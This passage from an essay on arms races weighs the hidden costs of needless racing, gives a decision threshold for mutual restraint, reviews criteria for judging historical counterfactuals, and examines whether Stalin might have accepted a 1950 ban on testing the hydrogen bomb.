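The costs of a race may be hard to see even when they are sums of money. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, including the missiles and aircraft to deliver them and related programmes. Adding future spending on dismantling weapons and managing waste brought the total to about $5.8 trillion. The study found that the government had never compiled such a total itself, so for half a century officials had approved new weapons without knowing what the whole effort had cost.

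To get the cost of needless racing from this total, one would have to subtract what the United States would have spent under mutual restraint, and nobody knows that figure because mutual restraint wasn't tried. Suppose a country spends $100 billion on a new weapon that both sides could have agreed to ban. Under the ban, it would have paid $5 billion for inspections and $20 billion for research in case the ban collapsed. It would also have wanted more tanks and aircraft to do the weapon's job. The race wasted $40 billion if these would have cost $35 billion, and nothing if they would have cost $75 billion, but the accounts would show $100 billion in either case.

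The size of the loss also depends on which agreement was possible. A treaty banning one kind of bomb would have left most of the nuclear budget unchanged. If the rival would have cheated on every treaty, all of the spending was needed.

The greatest harm from a nuclear race may be the added risk of war, which does not appear in a budget. Suppose a race adds a 1 in 500 chance of nuclear war each year. Over forty years that comes to about 8 per cent, an enormous risk given what such a war would do. If no such war happens, which is about 92 per cent likely, historians will find a few alarming incidents and no damage to count. Someone who judges the race by its results will then probably conclude that it was safe.

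People who credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace can make the same argument in reverse. If the weapons prevented a conventional third world war, the race had a benefit that is just as hard to see, because that war never happened. Hidden effects could therefore make a needless race less harmful than it appears, although for a weapon that added little to existing deterrents, they seem more likely to make it more harmful.

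### How sure does a government need to be?

A government can compare the two mistakes with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the rival is willing, L the loss from exploited restraint, and R the loss from a needless race. Each loss is measured against what the government would have got by making the right choice. If it holds back, it goes wrong only when the rival is unwilling, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it races, its expected loss is pR. Holding back is therefore better when pR is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when:

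p > L/(L + R)

Bohnet and Zeckhauser's gamble follows the same rule. Trusting a cheat lost $2 relative to the certain $10, and refusing a fair partner gave up an extra $5, so the threshold was 2/7, or 0.29. For an arms race, the two losses can be measured in any common unit, because only their ratio matters.

| | L | R | Restraint is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only the visible costs of a race | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
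| Adding its hidden costs | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Exploitation could be fatal | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Both mistakes could be fatal | 99 | 99 | 0.50 |
| Inspectors would catch cheating early; visible costs only | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Inspectors would catch cheating early; hidden costs added | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |

Suppose a cabinet thinks there is a 0.75 probability that its rival is willing. If it counts only the money in the budget, it sets R at 1 and races, because 0.75 is below the threshold of 0.90. If it also counts the risk of accidents and war, and this raises R to 6, it should hold back. Two ministers who agree about the rival can therefore disagree about racing because one has left something out of R.

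A large loss can be hard to see, like a risk of accidental war when no war happened, and a small one can be conspicuous, like a forbidden radar station that makes headlines but barely affects the military balance. The rule should count only the size of the loss, but a politician also has reason to care how visible it is. Suppose either mistake would do the country 10 units of harm, and voters would notice all of the harm from being cheated but only a tenth of the harm from a needless race. The country should choose restraint if the chance that the rival is willing to do the same is above 50 per cent. A leader who wants to minimise blame will require a chance above 10/(10 + 1), or about 91 per cent. He may therefore race when the chance is 85 per cent, even if he understands the rival perfectly well.

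Betrayal aversion can raise the threshold too. Under the formula that Bohnet and colleagues use, the American students' average answers imply that betrayal itself hurt about half as much as getting the worst result instead of the best. An aversion that strong would raise a threshold of 0.5 to 0.66, but a threshold of 0.9 only to 0.93, so it matters most when the two mistakes are about equally serious. A government probably should not count it at all, since citizens who lose a war through a broken treaty are no worse off than if they had lost it through bad luck.

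### When caution is rational

A defender of racing can accept all of this and still be right. If a rival that cheats could conquer the country, L is vastly greater than the cost of some unnecessary weapons. With L at 99 and R at 1, a government that is 95 per cent sure its rival would keep to restraint should still race. A needless race is also easier to correct, because the government can open talks the next year, whereas after a conquest it is too late to build weapons. On this view, people remember betrayals better than needless races because betrayals do more harm.

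Psychologists make a similar argument about individuals. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) set out error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake has consistently done more harm than the other, natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful one. A smoke alarm that goes off too often is better than one that misses a fire. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2018) suggest that general cynicism may be a sensible default for people of low competence, because it protects them from exploitation. A government with poor intelligence about a closed society could defend its cynicism on the same grounds.

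The argument is strongest where a single undetected violation would decide the outcome and the race itself is fairly safe. Those conditions did not hold for much of the nuclear competition. A race between nuclear powers could end in catastrophe, and if both mistakes are fatal, the threshold falls back to 0.5. Cheating on some agreements would not have been fatal, either. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, a rival that secretly builds one more type of bomb may gain very little. Good verification reduces L further, because it limits how far a cheat can get before the other side responds. So someone who says that a government could not safely trust its rival has to explain what the rival could have done with the particular weapon, and how long the government would have taken to notice.

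Even a very cautious government has a reason to make an offer, since asking a rival whether it would stop is much less dangerous than stopping first. Suppose a cabinet puts p at 0.75 and believes it needs 0.90 to hold back. If a willing rival is 3.5 times as likely as an unwilling one to accept a verifiable offer, as in the earlier example, acceptance would raise p to about 0.91. The cabinet could then hold back without changing its view of how bad exploitation would be. Declining to ask is therefore harder to defend than declining to stop, although an offer can have drawbacks, such as alarming allies or delaying a programme while the rival talks.

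Caution can justify racing against a rival that would probably accept restraint, but it can't justify believing that the rival would have refused. Officials easily move from the first position to the second, because "they would have cheated" is a simpler defence than "they probably would not have cheated, but we could not take the chance". Historians don't need this caution. Overestimating how willing Stalin was in 1950 won't expose their country to invasion, so they have no reason to prefer erring in one direction and should estimate p as accurately as they can.

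## What makes a claim about an untried agreement credible?

A historian has to describe events that never happened to estimate how a rival would have answered an offer that nobody made. Some of these descriptions rest on much better evidence than others, and political scientists have proposed rules for telling them apart.

### Why both sides of the argument need what-ifs

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that claims about what caused a single event depend on counterfactuals. By that argument, calling an arms race unavoidable also involves speculation, even if it may seem more factual than saying an agreement was possible. A researcher who thinks that C caused E, and who cannot run an experiment, can compare real cases with and without C, or imagine this one case without C and ask whether E would still have happened. Comparison works for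 voters because there are millions of them. There have been very few races between nuclear powers, so most explanations of a particular race rely on the second method.

Suppose an official says that two countries raced because country B wanted superiority. He implies that they would have raced less, or not at all, if B had only wanted to be safe. This implied claim is as counterfactual as the claim that B would have signed a treaty, and it needs the same kind of evidence. He should also say which alternative to the race he has in mind, such as a total ban or a ceiling.

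### Does the change fit with everything else?

Fearon's main requirement is cotenability, a term he took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone making a counterfactual argument supposes that one fact was different and relies on other facts to work out what would have followed. The change is cotenable with those other facts if they could still have been true had the change happened.

*What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) gives an example that fails this test. One might argue that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy. But this leaves out that a more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for Khrushchev to send missiles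 to.

To discredit a claim about how a rival would have answered an offer, a critic needs to show that whatever would have led the president to make the offer would also have changed the reply. For instance, if only a president desperate to cut spending would have proposed a halt, Moscow might have refused and waited for him to disarm anyway. Critics often object instead that the change itself was impossible, for example that no president could have made the offer. The political theorist Jon Elster held that a counterfactual is illegitimate if we have a theory that rules out its starting point. Fearon thinks this is the wrong objection, because whether a president could have made an offer has no direct bearing on how the rival would have replied.

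Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, distinguishes two questions that people confuse when they judge untried agreements. If there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen because the children had finished it, Virmajoki would have eaten bread for breakfast. But if there had been none because nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. One can ask what would have happened if only the oatmeal had been missing, or what would have happened in the most likely circumstances in which it was missing. Similarly, asking how B would have answered A's offer is a question about B's willingness. Asking what would have happened if A had been the sort of country to make that offer is a question about whether an agreement was ever achievable, which is much harder to answer.

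### The criteria

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out six criteria for judging counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Lebow proposed eight, four of which adapt theirs. The two lists can be combined into six questions.

| Question | Tetlock and Belkin | Lebow |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | Clarity | Clarity |
| How much history has to change? | Historical consistency, or the "minimal-rewrite rule" | Historical consistency; whatever makes the change possible must not undercut it |
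| What else would the change alter? | Cotenability | Cotenability; recognising that causes are interconnected |
| Why would each step lead to the next? | Consistency with established theory; consistency with established statistics; projectability | Consistency with theory |
| How likely are all the steps together? | – | Avoiding the conjunction fallacy, which is to overlook how quickly probabilities shrink as steps accumulate |
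| Would later events have undone the result? | – | Considering second-order counterfactuals |

Projectability means that the general principles behind the argument must also hold in other cases that we can check. If a historian argues that B would have accepted a ban because poor countries accept limits on expensive weapons, other poor countries should have accepted such limits too. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, treats this criterion and the statistical one as part of the theoretical one, since a theory that failed either test would not be well established.

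Under the minimal-rewrite rule, a counterfactual should change as little of known history as possible. Reversing the result of a close election or a narrowly successful assassination satisfies the rule easily, because almost everything else can stay the same. Levy adds that it matters why leaders passed over an option. Imagining that a lost message arrived is a small change, but imagining that leaders chose an option they thought was not worth its drawbacks, or would hurt them at home, is a large one. Many untried offers would require a large change, since governments tend not to make offers they expect the other side to refuse. So a claim that two countries nearly reached an agreement often breaks the rule, even when the claim that the rival was willing is sound.

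The requirement of a good theory is the hardest to meet. Lebow thinks international relations has no generally accepted theories, and he cites research on how this affected Cold War scholarship. The view that the Soviet Union was expansionist was so popular that American scholars and policymakers accepted counterfactuals that would not have met Tetlock and Belkin's criteria. Neither that view nor the rival view that Moscow was acting defensively was precise enough for evidence to refute it.

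Virmajoki suggests keeping several theories and working out what each implies. A historian might conclude that a rival would have accepted an offer with probability 0.8 if the spiral model is right and 0.3 if the deterrence model is right. Someone who finds the two models equally credible would average these to 0.55. A reader who disagrees can see whether the dispute is over the documents or the models.

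### An invented case

Countries A and B are each developing a bomb that circles the earth until its owner calls it down. In March, A's cabinet authorises the foreign minister to propose a ban on tests by either country at a conference in April. He falls ill, and his deputy does not make the proposal. A tests its bomb in September, and B tests one a year later. A historian claims that if the minister had been well, B would have accepted the ban and neither country would have tested for ten years.

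1. **Name the offer, its date and who could have made it.** The minister would have proposed a ban on tests in April, with the cabinet behind him. Each side's radar could detect a test in orbit, so the ban needed no inspectors. A claim that "B would have agreed to stop racing" would be too vague to check.
2. **Make the smallest change.** The minister stays healthy. If the cabinet had rejected the proposal, the historian would have needed different ministers, who might have changed much else.
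3. **Ask what else would have been different.** The historian's best evidence is a letter in which B's leader calls orbital bombs a nightmare. But he wrote it in October, after A's test had frightened him. In the imagined history there is no test, so the letter says little about how he felt in April. The minister had also meant to denounce B's troop movements at the conference, which might have soured the talks.
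4. **Trace each link to acceptance and compliance.** For every link, the historian needs evidence from the time and a reason to think that people generally behave that way.
5. **Multiply the probabilities.** Each one should be the probability that the link holds if all the earlier ones have held.

| Link | Evidence | Probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's leader agrees to negotiate | In February he told his ministers that the bomb cost too much | 0.7 | 0.70 |
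| The two sides settle the terms | Both trust their radar, but B wants to allow tests on the ground | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Both governments ratify | A's parliament narrowly approved a similar treaty the year before | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Neither side tests for ten years | Radar would expose a test, but B's rocket designers are influential | 0.7 | 0.24 |

The historian considers every link likely, yet the chance of the whole result is only about one in four. The chance is much lower for longer stories. Lebow imagines that Mozart lived to 65 and created an alternative to romanticism, which restrained nationalism and so prevented both world wars. With five steps at 50 per cent each, the probability is about 3 per cent. Levy therefore trusts short-range counterfactuals most. It is much easier to judge what B's leader would have said in April than what his successors would have done nine years later.

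B's leader had a 0.7 chance of agreeing to negotiate, so the figure of 0.24 doesn't mean that B would probably have refused. A's own parliament could have rejected the treaty afterwards. The claim that B was probably willing to talk is therefore consistent with the claim that a lasting ban was unlikely.

Multiplying the links' separate probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the links depend on one another. Suppose the probability of each link depends only on whether B's leader badly wanted a ban, which is 70 per cent likely. Each link has a probability of 0.9 if he did and 0.23 if he did not. The overall probability of each link is still about 0.7, but the chance that all four hold is 0.46, nearly twice as high as before. The fifth step therefore uses the probability of each link given the earlier ones, since a leader who has already negotiated, signed and ratified a treaty is more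 likely to want it than he seemed at the start.

The calculation also covers only one offer, but a missed opportunity in Larson's sense requires only that some agreement would have been acceptable. If A could have made three different offers, each with a 0.24 chance of lasting success, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would have worked would be 0.56. But the same leader would have answered all three, so the outcomes would not have been independent, and the chance lies between 0.24 and 0.56. Lebow therefore asks researchers to say whether they are predicting one particular world, a group of similar worlds, or anything other than what happened. He adds that the low probability of any one alternative doesn't make the actual outcome inevitable.

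Later events might have returned the two countries to their original course. A and B might have kept their ban, for example, but raced to put bombs on the seabed instead. Levy calls such cases "redirecting counterfactuals" and illustrates them with a remark by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. Some people argued that the United States escalated the war in Vietnam because of an attack on its base at Pleiku in 1965. Bundy compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would soon come along. The same reasoning applies to missed chances. If A's cabinet could have repeated its proposal in June and didn't, the minister's illness in April explains very little about the race.

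### How experts go wrong

A careful procedure still depends on the person who supplies the probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described asking specialists to judge historical what-ifs and to imagine new discoveries in the Kremlin archives. The specialists scrutinised unwelcome discoveries more closely than welcome ones. Some of this is reasonable, because a scholar with good grounds for a view should be slow to give it up over one surprising document. But if he also accepts documents that suit him without checking them, he will become more confident after reading almost any archive.

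Lebow reports that he and Tetlock surveyed international relations specialists. Those who put most faith in general theories, such as nuclear deterrence, were the most dismissive of plausible what-ifs and the most likely to argue that later events would have put history back on track. That kind of argument is therefore easy to abuse, since someone who wants to believe that a race was inevitable can always imagine another event that would have led to it.

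Small changes in a question can also change the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. Logically, both questions should have the same answer. Yet the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they answered the second. Someone judging an untried agreement could guard against this by estimating, on separate days, the chance that the rival would have agreed and the chance that it would not have. If the two add up to much more or less than 1, at least one estimate is wrong.

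Knowing the outcome distorts judgement as well. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), had students estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had actually given for things that then happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. After an arms race, this bias should make people too sure that no offer could have prevented the race, and officials may sincerely recall having known that the rival would refuse.

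Thinking through alternatives reduces this bias, but it can also lead people to overestimate how likely those alternatives were. In another experiment by Tetlock and Lebow, one group of experts judged how inevitable the missile crisis was. A second group first read about three points where it could have gone differently, and a third also read arguments for why each was plausible. The more detail the experts had, the less inevitable the crisis seemed to them. They might have recovered a proper sense of uncertainty, or the detail itself might have swayed them. Earlier research by Lee Ross and colleagues found that people who read made-up accounts of what became of patients after therapy thought those outcomes more likely, even when they knew the accounts were hypothetical. A vivid book about how two leaders could have banned a weapon may therefore persuade its readers, and its author, more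 than the evidence warrants.

### Making experts write down their odds

*Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) proposed a way to make such arguments more rigorous. American experts disagree about which decisions spoiled relations with China. The researchers interviewed 15 of them, read the work of many more, and sorted their opinions into four schools according to how aggressive and how strong each thought China was. They then estimated the probability each school would give to each of five possible futures. They judged that the most alarmed school would put the chance of China matching American military strength at 70 per cent, and the least alarmed at 10 per cent.

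Next, they considered four changes to the past, in which the United States pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, took a firmer line in a dispute over the Scarborough Shoal, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or did not invade Afghanistan and Iraq. For each change, they estimated how each school would revise its view of China, and used a Bayesian net, a model of linked probabilities, to calculate new forecasts. With four schools, five futures and four changes, this produced 80 forecasts.

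The forecasts hardly changed. Even the most alarmed school lowered its estimate of the chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years only from 39 to 32 per cent when assuming a better-defended Taiwan. Scoblic and colleagues infer that some famous turning points may have mattered much less than the arguments about them suggest. They suspect that experts focus on apparent blunders because these are easy to imagine undone, and favour what-ifs that justify policies they already support.

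The result is weaker than its precise figures suggest, because the researchers estimated the experts' beliefs themselves instead of asking for them. If they underestimated how much a school would revise its view of China, that error alone would make the forecasts barely move. The method also measures only how much a different past would change experts' views, so it cannot show whether all four schools misunderstand China. Scoblic and colleagues call it a silver standard because no gold standard is available. None of the four changes they considered was an offer of mutual restraint.

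Writing down odds could still help with untried agreements. Before an archive opens, two historians might record their estimates of the chance that B's leader wanted a ban, say 0.8 and 0.3, and list the documents that would change their minds. Each would then find it harder to explain away evidence against their estimate.

### Can anyone test such a claim?

Many historians would reject the whole exercise. E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games. In Levy's summary, critics complain that people choose the turning point arbitrarily, speculate about what followed, and reach conclusions that suit their politics. Goodman, who gave the field the idea of cotenability, held that no direct empirical test of a counterfactual is possible. Careful methods have not brought agreement either. Lebow concluded that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination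 at Sarajevo, while the historian Paul Schroeder thought that preventing the war would have taken too many changes, all of them too difficult.

Defenders of counterfactuals reply that historians who avoid what-ifs usually rely on them without saying so. Carr himself wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution. Lebow points out that this implies socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Ordinary history also relies heavily on inference, because leaders seldom record their motives and historians seldom accept the recorded ones at face value.

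Evidence can also undermine a claim about what would have happened, even though nobody can observe the alternative. After the missile crisis, former Kennedy administration officials said that Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer at the Bay of Pigs and over Berlin. According to Lebow, they had no evidence for this, but it became the conventional wisdom and helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships. This removed the reason for thinking that he would have backed off if Kennedy had been firmer.

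Scoblic and colleagues also point to research in which forecasters judged what-if questions about simulated worlds, where an experimenter can rerun history. They report that it supports their view that good forecasters can assign sensible odds to such questions. But a simulation follows fixed rules, so success there is only modest evidence that anyone can judge what the Politburo would have done.

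The sceptics are right that nobody can check the final result, and Lebow concedes that his criteria can only rule out poor counterfactuals, not prove good ones. This is a bigger problem for some links than for others. In the invented case, minutes of an April meeting where B's leader discussed a test ban could raise the first probability from 0.7 to 0.95 or lower it to 0.1. No document could change the last probability as much, because it depends on how B's rocket designers and later leaders would have behaved under a treaty that never existed.

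## Would Stalin have agreed to forgo the hydrogen bomb?

A ban on the hydrogen bomb is the best documented case of an agreement that nobody proposed. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei, and the first ones had the force of roughly 13,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse the nuclei of a second fuel, such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Scientists expected it to be about 1,000 times as powerful. In the autumn of 1949 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew how to build one, so a ban would not have made either country give up a weapon it already had.

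### The choices before Truman

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, recounted the American response in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his fellow commissioners to make an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which officials called "the Super". The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez also campaigned for it, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice.

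The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and its report remained secret until 1974. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, quotes it at length in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975). The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present hoped nobody would develop it, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

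Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never building it. They hoped the American example would help limit war but did not rely on Stalin to follow it. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs.

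Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to make the commitment depend on the Soviet response. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect preparations that had reached the point of a test, even without a system of controls. Like the majority, they counted on atomic bombs for retaliation if another country broke the pledge.

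Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb. In November Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. Acheson could not understand why Oppenheimer and Conant thought American restraint might lead to Soviet restraint, and according to Bundy neither man ever gave a solid reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman a paper arguing that a Soviet monopoly of the weapon would be intolerable and that a unilateral American decision not to build it would not prevent such a monopoly. By 19 January Truman found the argument persuasive.

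On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes and recommended going ahead. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who was probably repeating Acheson's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. He asked about Soviet capability because nobody had given him a proposal that depended on what the Soviet Union was willing to do.

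### A ban that needed no inspectors

Bundy argued that the United States had a much better option than either renouncing the hydrogen bomb unilaterally or pursuing an all-out programme. It could have proposed what he called a thermonuclear test ban, under which neither government would set off a fusion explosion large enough to enter the international atmosphere. He admitted that the details drew partly on hindsight, but he thought Fermi and Rabi had already supplied the essential idea.

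The idea depended on two technical facts. First, nobody could be confident of having a hydrogen bomb without exploding one. The advisory committee had written that only an actual test would add much to its confidence in a design, and that many tests might be necessary. Second, such an explosion could be detected from a great distance. An American monitoring system had just picked up the first Soviet atomic test, which Moscow had not announced. The two governments could therefore have banned hydrogen bomb tests and checked compliance without sending inspectors onto each other's territory. Both could also have continued their theoretical work as insurance. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere worked without inspectors in much the same way.

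The ban would have been harder to draft than Bundy's outline suggests. American scientists were already planning a 1951 test of a "booster", an atomic bomb in which a little fusion fuel makes the fission more efficient, and the advisory committee supported the test. A strict ban on fusion explosions would have stopped it. A looser ban might have allowed the device that the Soviet Union exploded in 1953, in which a large fission charge ignited a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. A limit on explosive power could not have separated fission bombs from bombs that used fusion, because in November 1952 the United States tested a pure fission bomb more powerful than that Soviet device. Negotiators could have agreed on a low limit for explosions of every kind, but each side would then have given up powerful fission bombs as well as the hydrogen bomb.

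Bundy also discussed only how the Americans could detect a Soviet test, but Stalin would have wanted to know that the Americans were not testing either. His spies and the American press might have been enough. A month after the first American hydrogen explosion, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, told its scientists that he had information pointing to such a test. But a government that suspected a trick would probably have wanted more reliable evidence.

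The United States could have made an offer without losing much time. It did not test a hydrogen bomb until 33 months after Truman's decision, so diplomats could have spent half a year talking to Moscow while the theorists kept working. Nobody in Washington developed the idea. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and no evidence that Acheson studied their proposal. Few people knew about the debate, and the committee's members respected the secrecy while the bomb's supporters lobbied. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on the American plan for international control in 1946 and had seen Moscow reject it. Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less binding than that one would arouse too much opposition within the government to win approval in time.

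Bundy believed that Washington and Moscow might have missed a great opportunity, but he did not say that Stalin would have readily accepted a ban or that it would have lasted. He even thought that Truman made the right decision on the choice his advisers gave him, but he objected that nobody had explored a ban as an alternative.

Bundy had become Oppenheimer's friend, and in the same essay he urged the Reagan-era public to support a treaty banning all nuclear tests. He had been secretary to a panel of State Department consultants, led by Oppenheimer, which in 1952 recommended that the United States not carry out its first hydrogen bomb test. This background could have made him too hopeful about a ban, but it matters less for his account of what happened in Washington, which other historians can check against the documents.

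The 1952 panel was part of a last attempt to stop the weapon. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the Second World War, believed that the chance of an agreement would disappear once anyone tested a real hydrogen bomb. Early that year he took his case to Acheson, who would not try to stop a programme that had so much technical success and political support. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban, though he did reject a suggestion to wait until after the presidential election, because he thought this would let politics affect national security. The test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the vote.

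In *Crossing the Rubicon*, a 1989 article in *International Security*, the historian Barton Bernstein examined this attempt and asked whether the United States had missed an opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. By Larson's definition, the answer depends on whether Stalin would have preferred a ban to no agreement, which cannot be determined from American records. An offer in 1952 would also have reached Stalin when he was in a worse state than in 1949. That November he ordered the arrest of the leading Kremlin doctors, including his own.

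### The cost of being wrong

Strauss believed the United States would have been at Stalin's mercy if it had followed Oppenheimer's advice. He doubted the country would have had time to catch up after a successful Soviet test. York tested this fear by imagining two worlds in which the United States gives up the Super in 1950 and the Soviet Union goes ahead with its own anyway. In both, American scientists keep improving atomic bombs, and the Soviet test of August 1953 shocks Washington into a crash programme. The two worlds differ only in how soon the Soviet Union tests a true "superbomb", one that uses a small fission explosion to ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size.

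| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test with fusion fuel | August 1953, about 400 kilotons | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb test | November 1952, 10 megatons | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955, 1.6 megatons | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

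A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

York calculated that an American programme begun after the Soviet test of August 1953 would have produced a superbomb by April 1956 at the pace of the real one. He expected it to move faster, because theoretical work and the booster tests would have continued and computers had improved greatly since 1950. In his worst case, the Soviet Union would have tested a superbomb about five months before the United States. Building a large stockpile takes much longer than that, and the United States had more production capacity.

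The Soviet test of 1953 would not have given Moscow an advantage in the meantime. In November 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton all-fission bomb, which the physicist Hans Bethe had originally proposed as a substitute for the Super. York assumed that the United States would have tested it at least as early without a hydrogen bomb programme. The United States also had a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs. York concluded that the disaster Strauss feared would almost certainly not have happened.

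York wrote without access to Soviet records, and evidence from them has since weakened part of his argument. He thought the 1952 American test, Mike, had shown Soviet scientists that a better design existed, and that they might have learned something from its fallout. But Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports evidence that the Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. That evidence comes from German Goncharov, a physicist who had worked at the main Soviet weapons laboratory since the 1950s and drew on a presidential archive closed to foreign scholars.

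Even so, Goncharov's account in *The Race Accelerates* supports York's view that the Soviet Union would have taken longer to build a superbomb without American tests. According to Goncharov, the Soviet government ordered a more powerful version of its August 1953 bomb that November, but the design proved to be a dead end. Then on 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb, which convinced the Soviet scientists that an effective design existed, and they found the crucial principle within about two months. Some of them had been looking for a two-stage bomb since before Mike, so they would probably have found it eventually. But York's worst case assumes that they would have had a superbomb in November 1955 even without the American test that sent them back to the problem, which is rather pessimistic.

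York was in effect arguing that L, the loss from exploited restraint, was small. He thought American restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an eventual agreement, but that the benefit would have been great enough to justify some small risk. If L had been one-ninth of the loss from a needless race, for example, restraint would have been the better choice as long as the chance that Moscow would reciprocate was above 10 per cent. Someone could therefore agree with York while thinking that Stalin would probably have refused.

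Bundy accepted York's technical argument but disagreed with him about the politics. A president who had decided alone to stay out of the race, and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough, would have suffered very heavy political damage. Even if he knew the country was safe, his opponents would have said he had let Stalin get ahead.

This is a strong objection to the majority's unconditional renunciation, but a weaker one to a mutual ban. Under a ban the United States could have continued its theoretical work, so it would have had less catching up to do. A Soviet test would also have been a clear violation, and the president could have responded at once with a crash programme that had wide support. His opponents would still have called him naive for signing, and he might have struggled to explain why a five-month Soviet lead did not matter.

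### What the Soviet Union was doing

The Soviet Union was studying the hydrogen bomb well before Truman made his decision. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, traces the first official Soviet discussions to 1945, the year intelligence about American research began to arrive. On 13 March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the early American design for the Super. Stalin had a translation in April. On 10 June the government ordered its weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and gave the Academy of Sciences 48 hours to set up a second group of theorists. By that autumn one of them, Andrei Sakharov, had thought of a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which became the "Layer Cake" tested in 1953.

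Acheson's advisers were therefore right to assume in 1949 that the Russians were going ahead. But Stalin may have ordered the work out of fear, so his order is poor evidence of whether he would have accepted a ban. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took Fuchs's papers as proof of an intensive American effort. In fact, American research on the Super had never had a very high priority.

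Soviet scientists moved from studying the hydrogen bomb to designing one shortly after Truman's announcement. The committee in charge of the atomic project discussed it within four days. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered work on two designs, starting with a one-megaton Layer Cake. It wanted to test a smaller model in June 1952 and have the full device ready in 1954. The timing suggests a reaction to Truman, but the order might have come anyway, since the first atomic bomb was finished and its designers were free for other work.

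Holloway concludes from Goncharov's evidence that American actions affected the direction and pace of the Soviet programme. Fuchs's information, Truman's decision and the tests of 1952 and 1954 each made the work more urgent. This is evidence that Stalin would speed up when the Americans did, but it is not evidence that he would have stopped if they had stopped.

At a meeting in July 1950, Soviet designers considered an improved atomic bomb 50 to 100 times as powerful as their first, which would have fully matched the Layer Cake. They decided that it could not replace a hydrogen bomb, partly because fusion offered almost unlimited power. Similarly, Bethe's American substitute became a backup to the Super. If Stalin had asked his scientists about a ban, some would probably have argued against it. But the meeting took place after Truman had committed the United States to the hydrogen bomb,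 so it is weak evidence of what they would have advised in 1949.

### Sakharov, Gromyko and the Baruch Plan

The most damaging testimony against Oppenheimer's majority comes from Sakharov. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have seen an American decision to abandon or suspend the work as either a cunning trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have carried on in either case, to avoid the trap or exploit the mistake.

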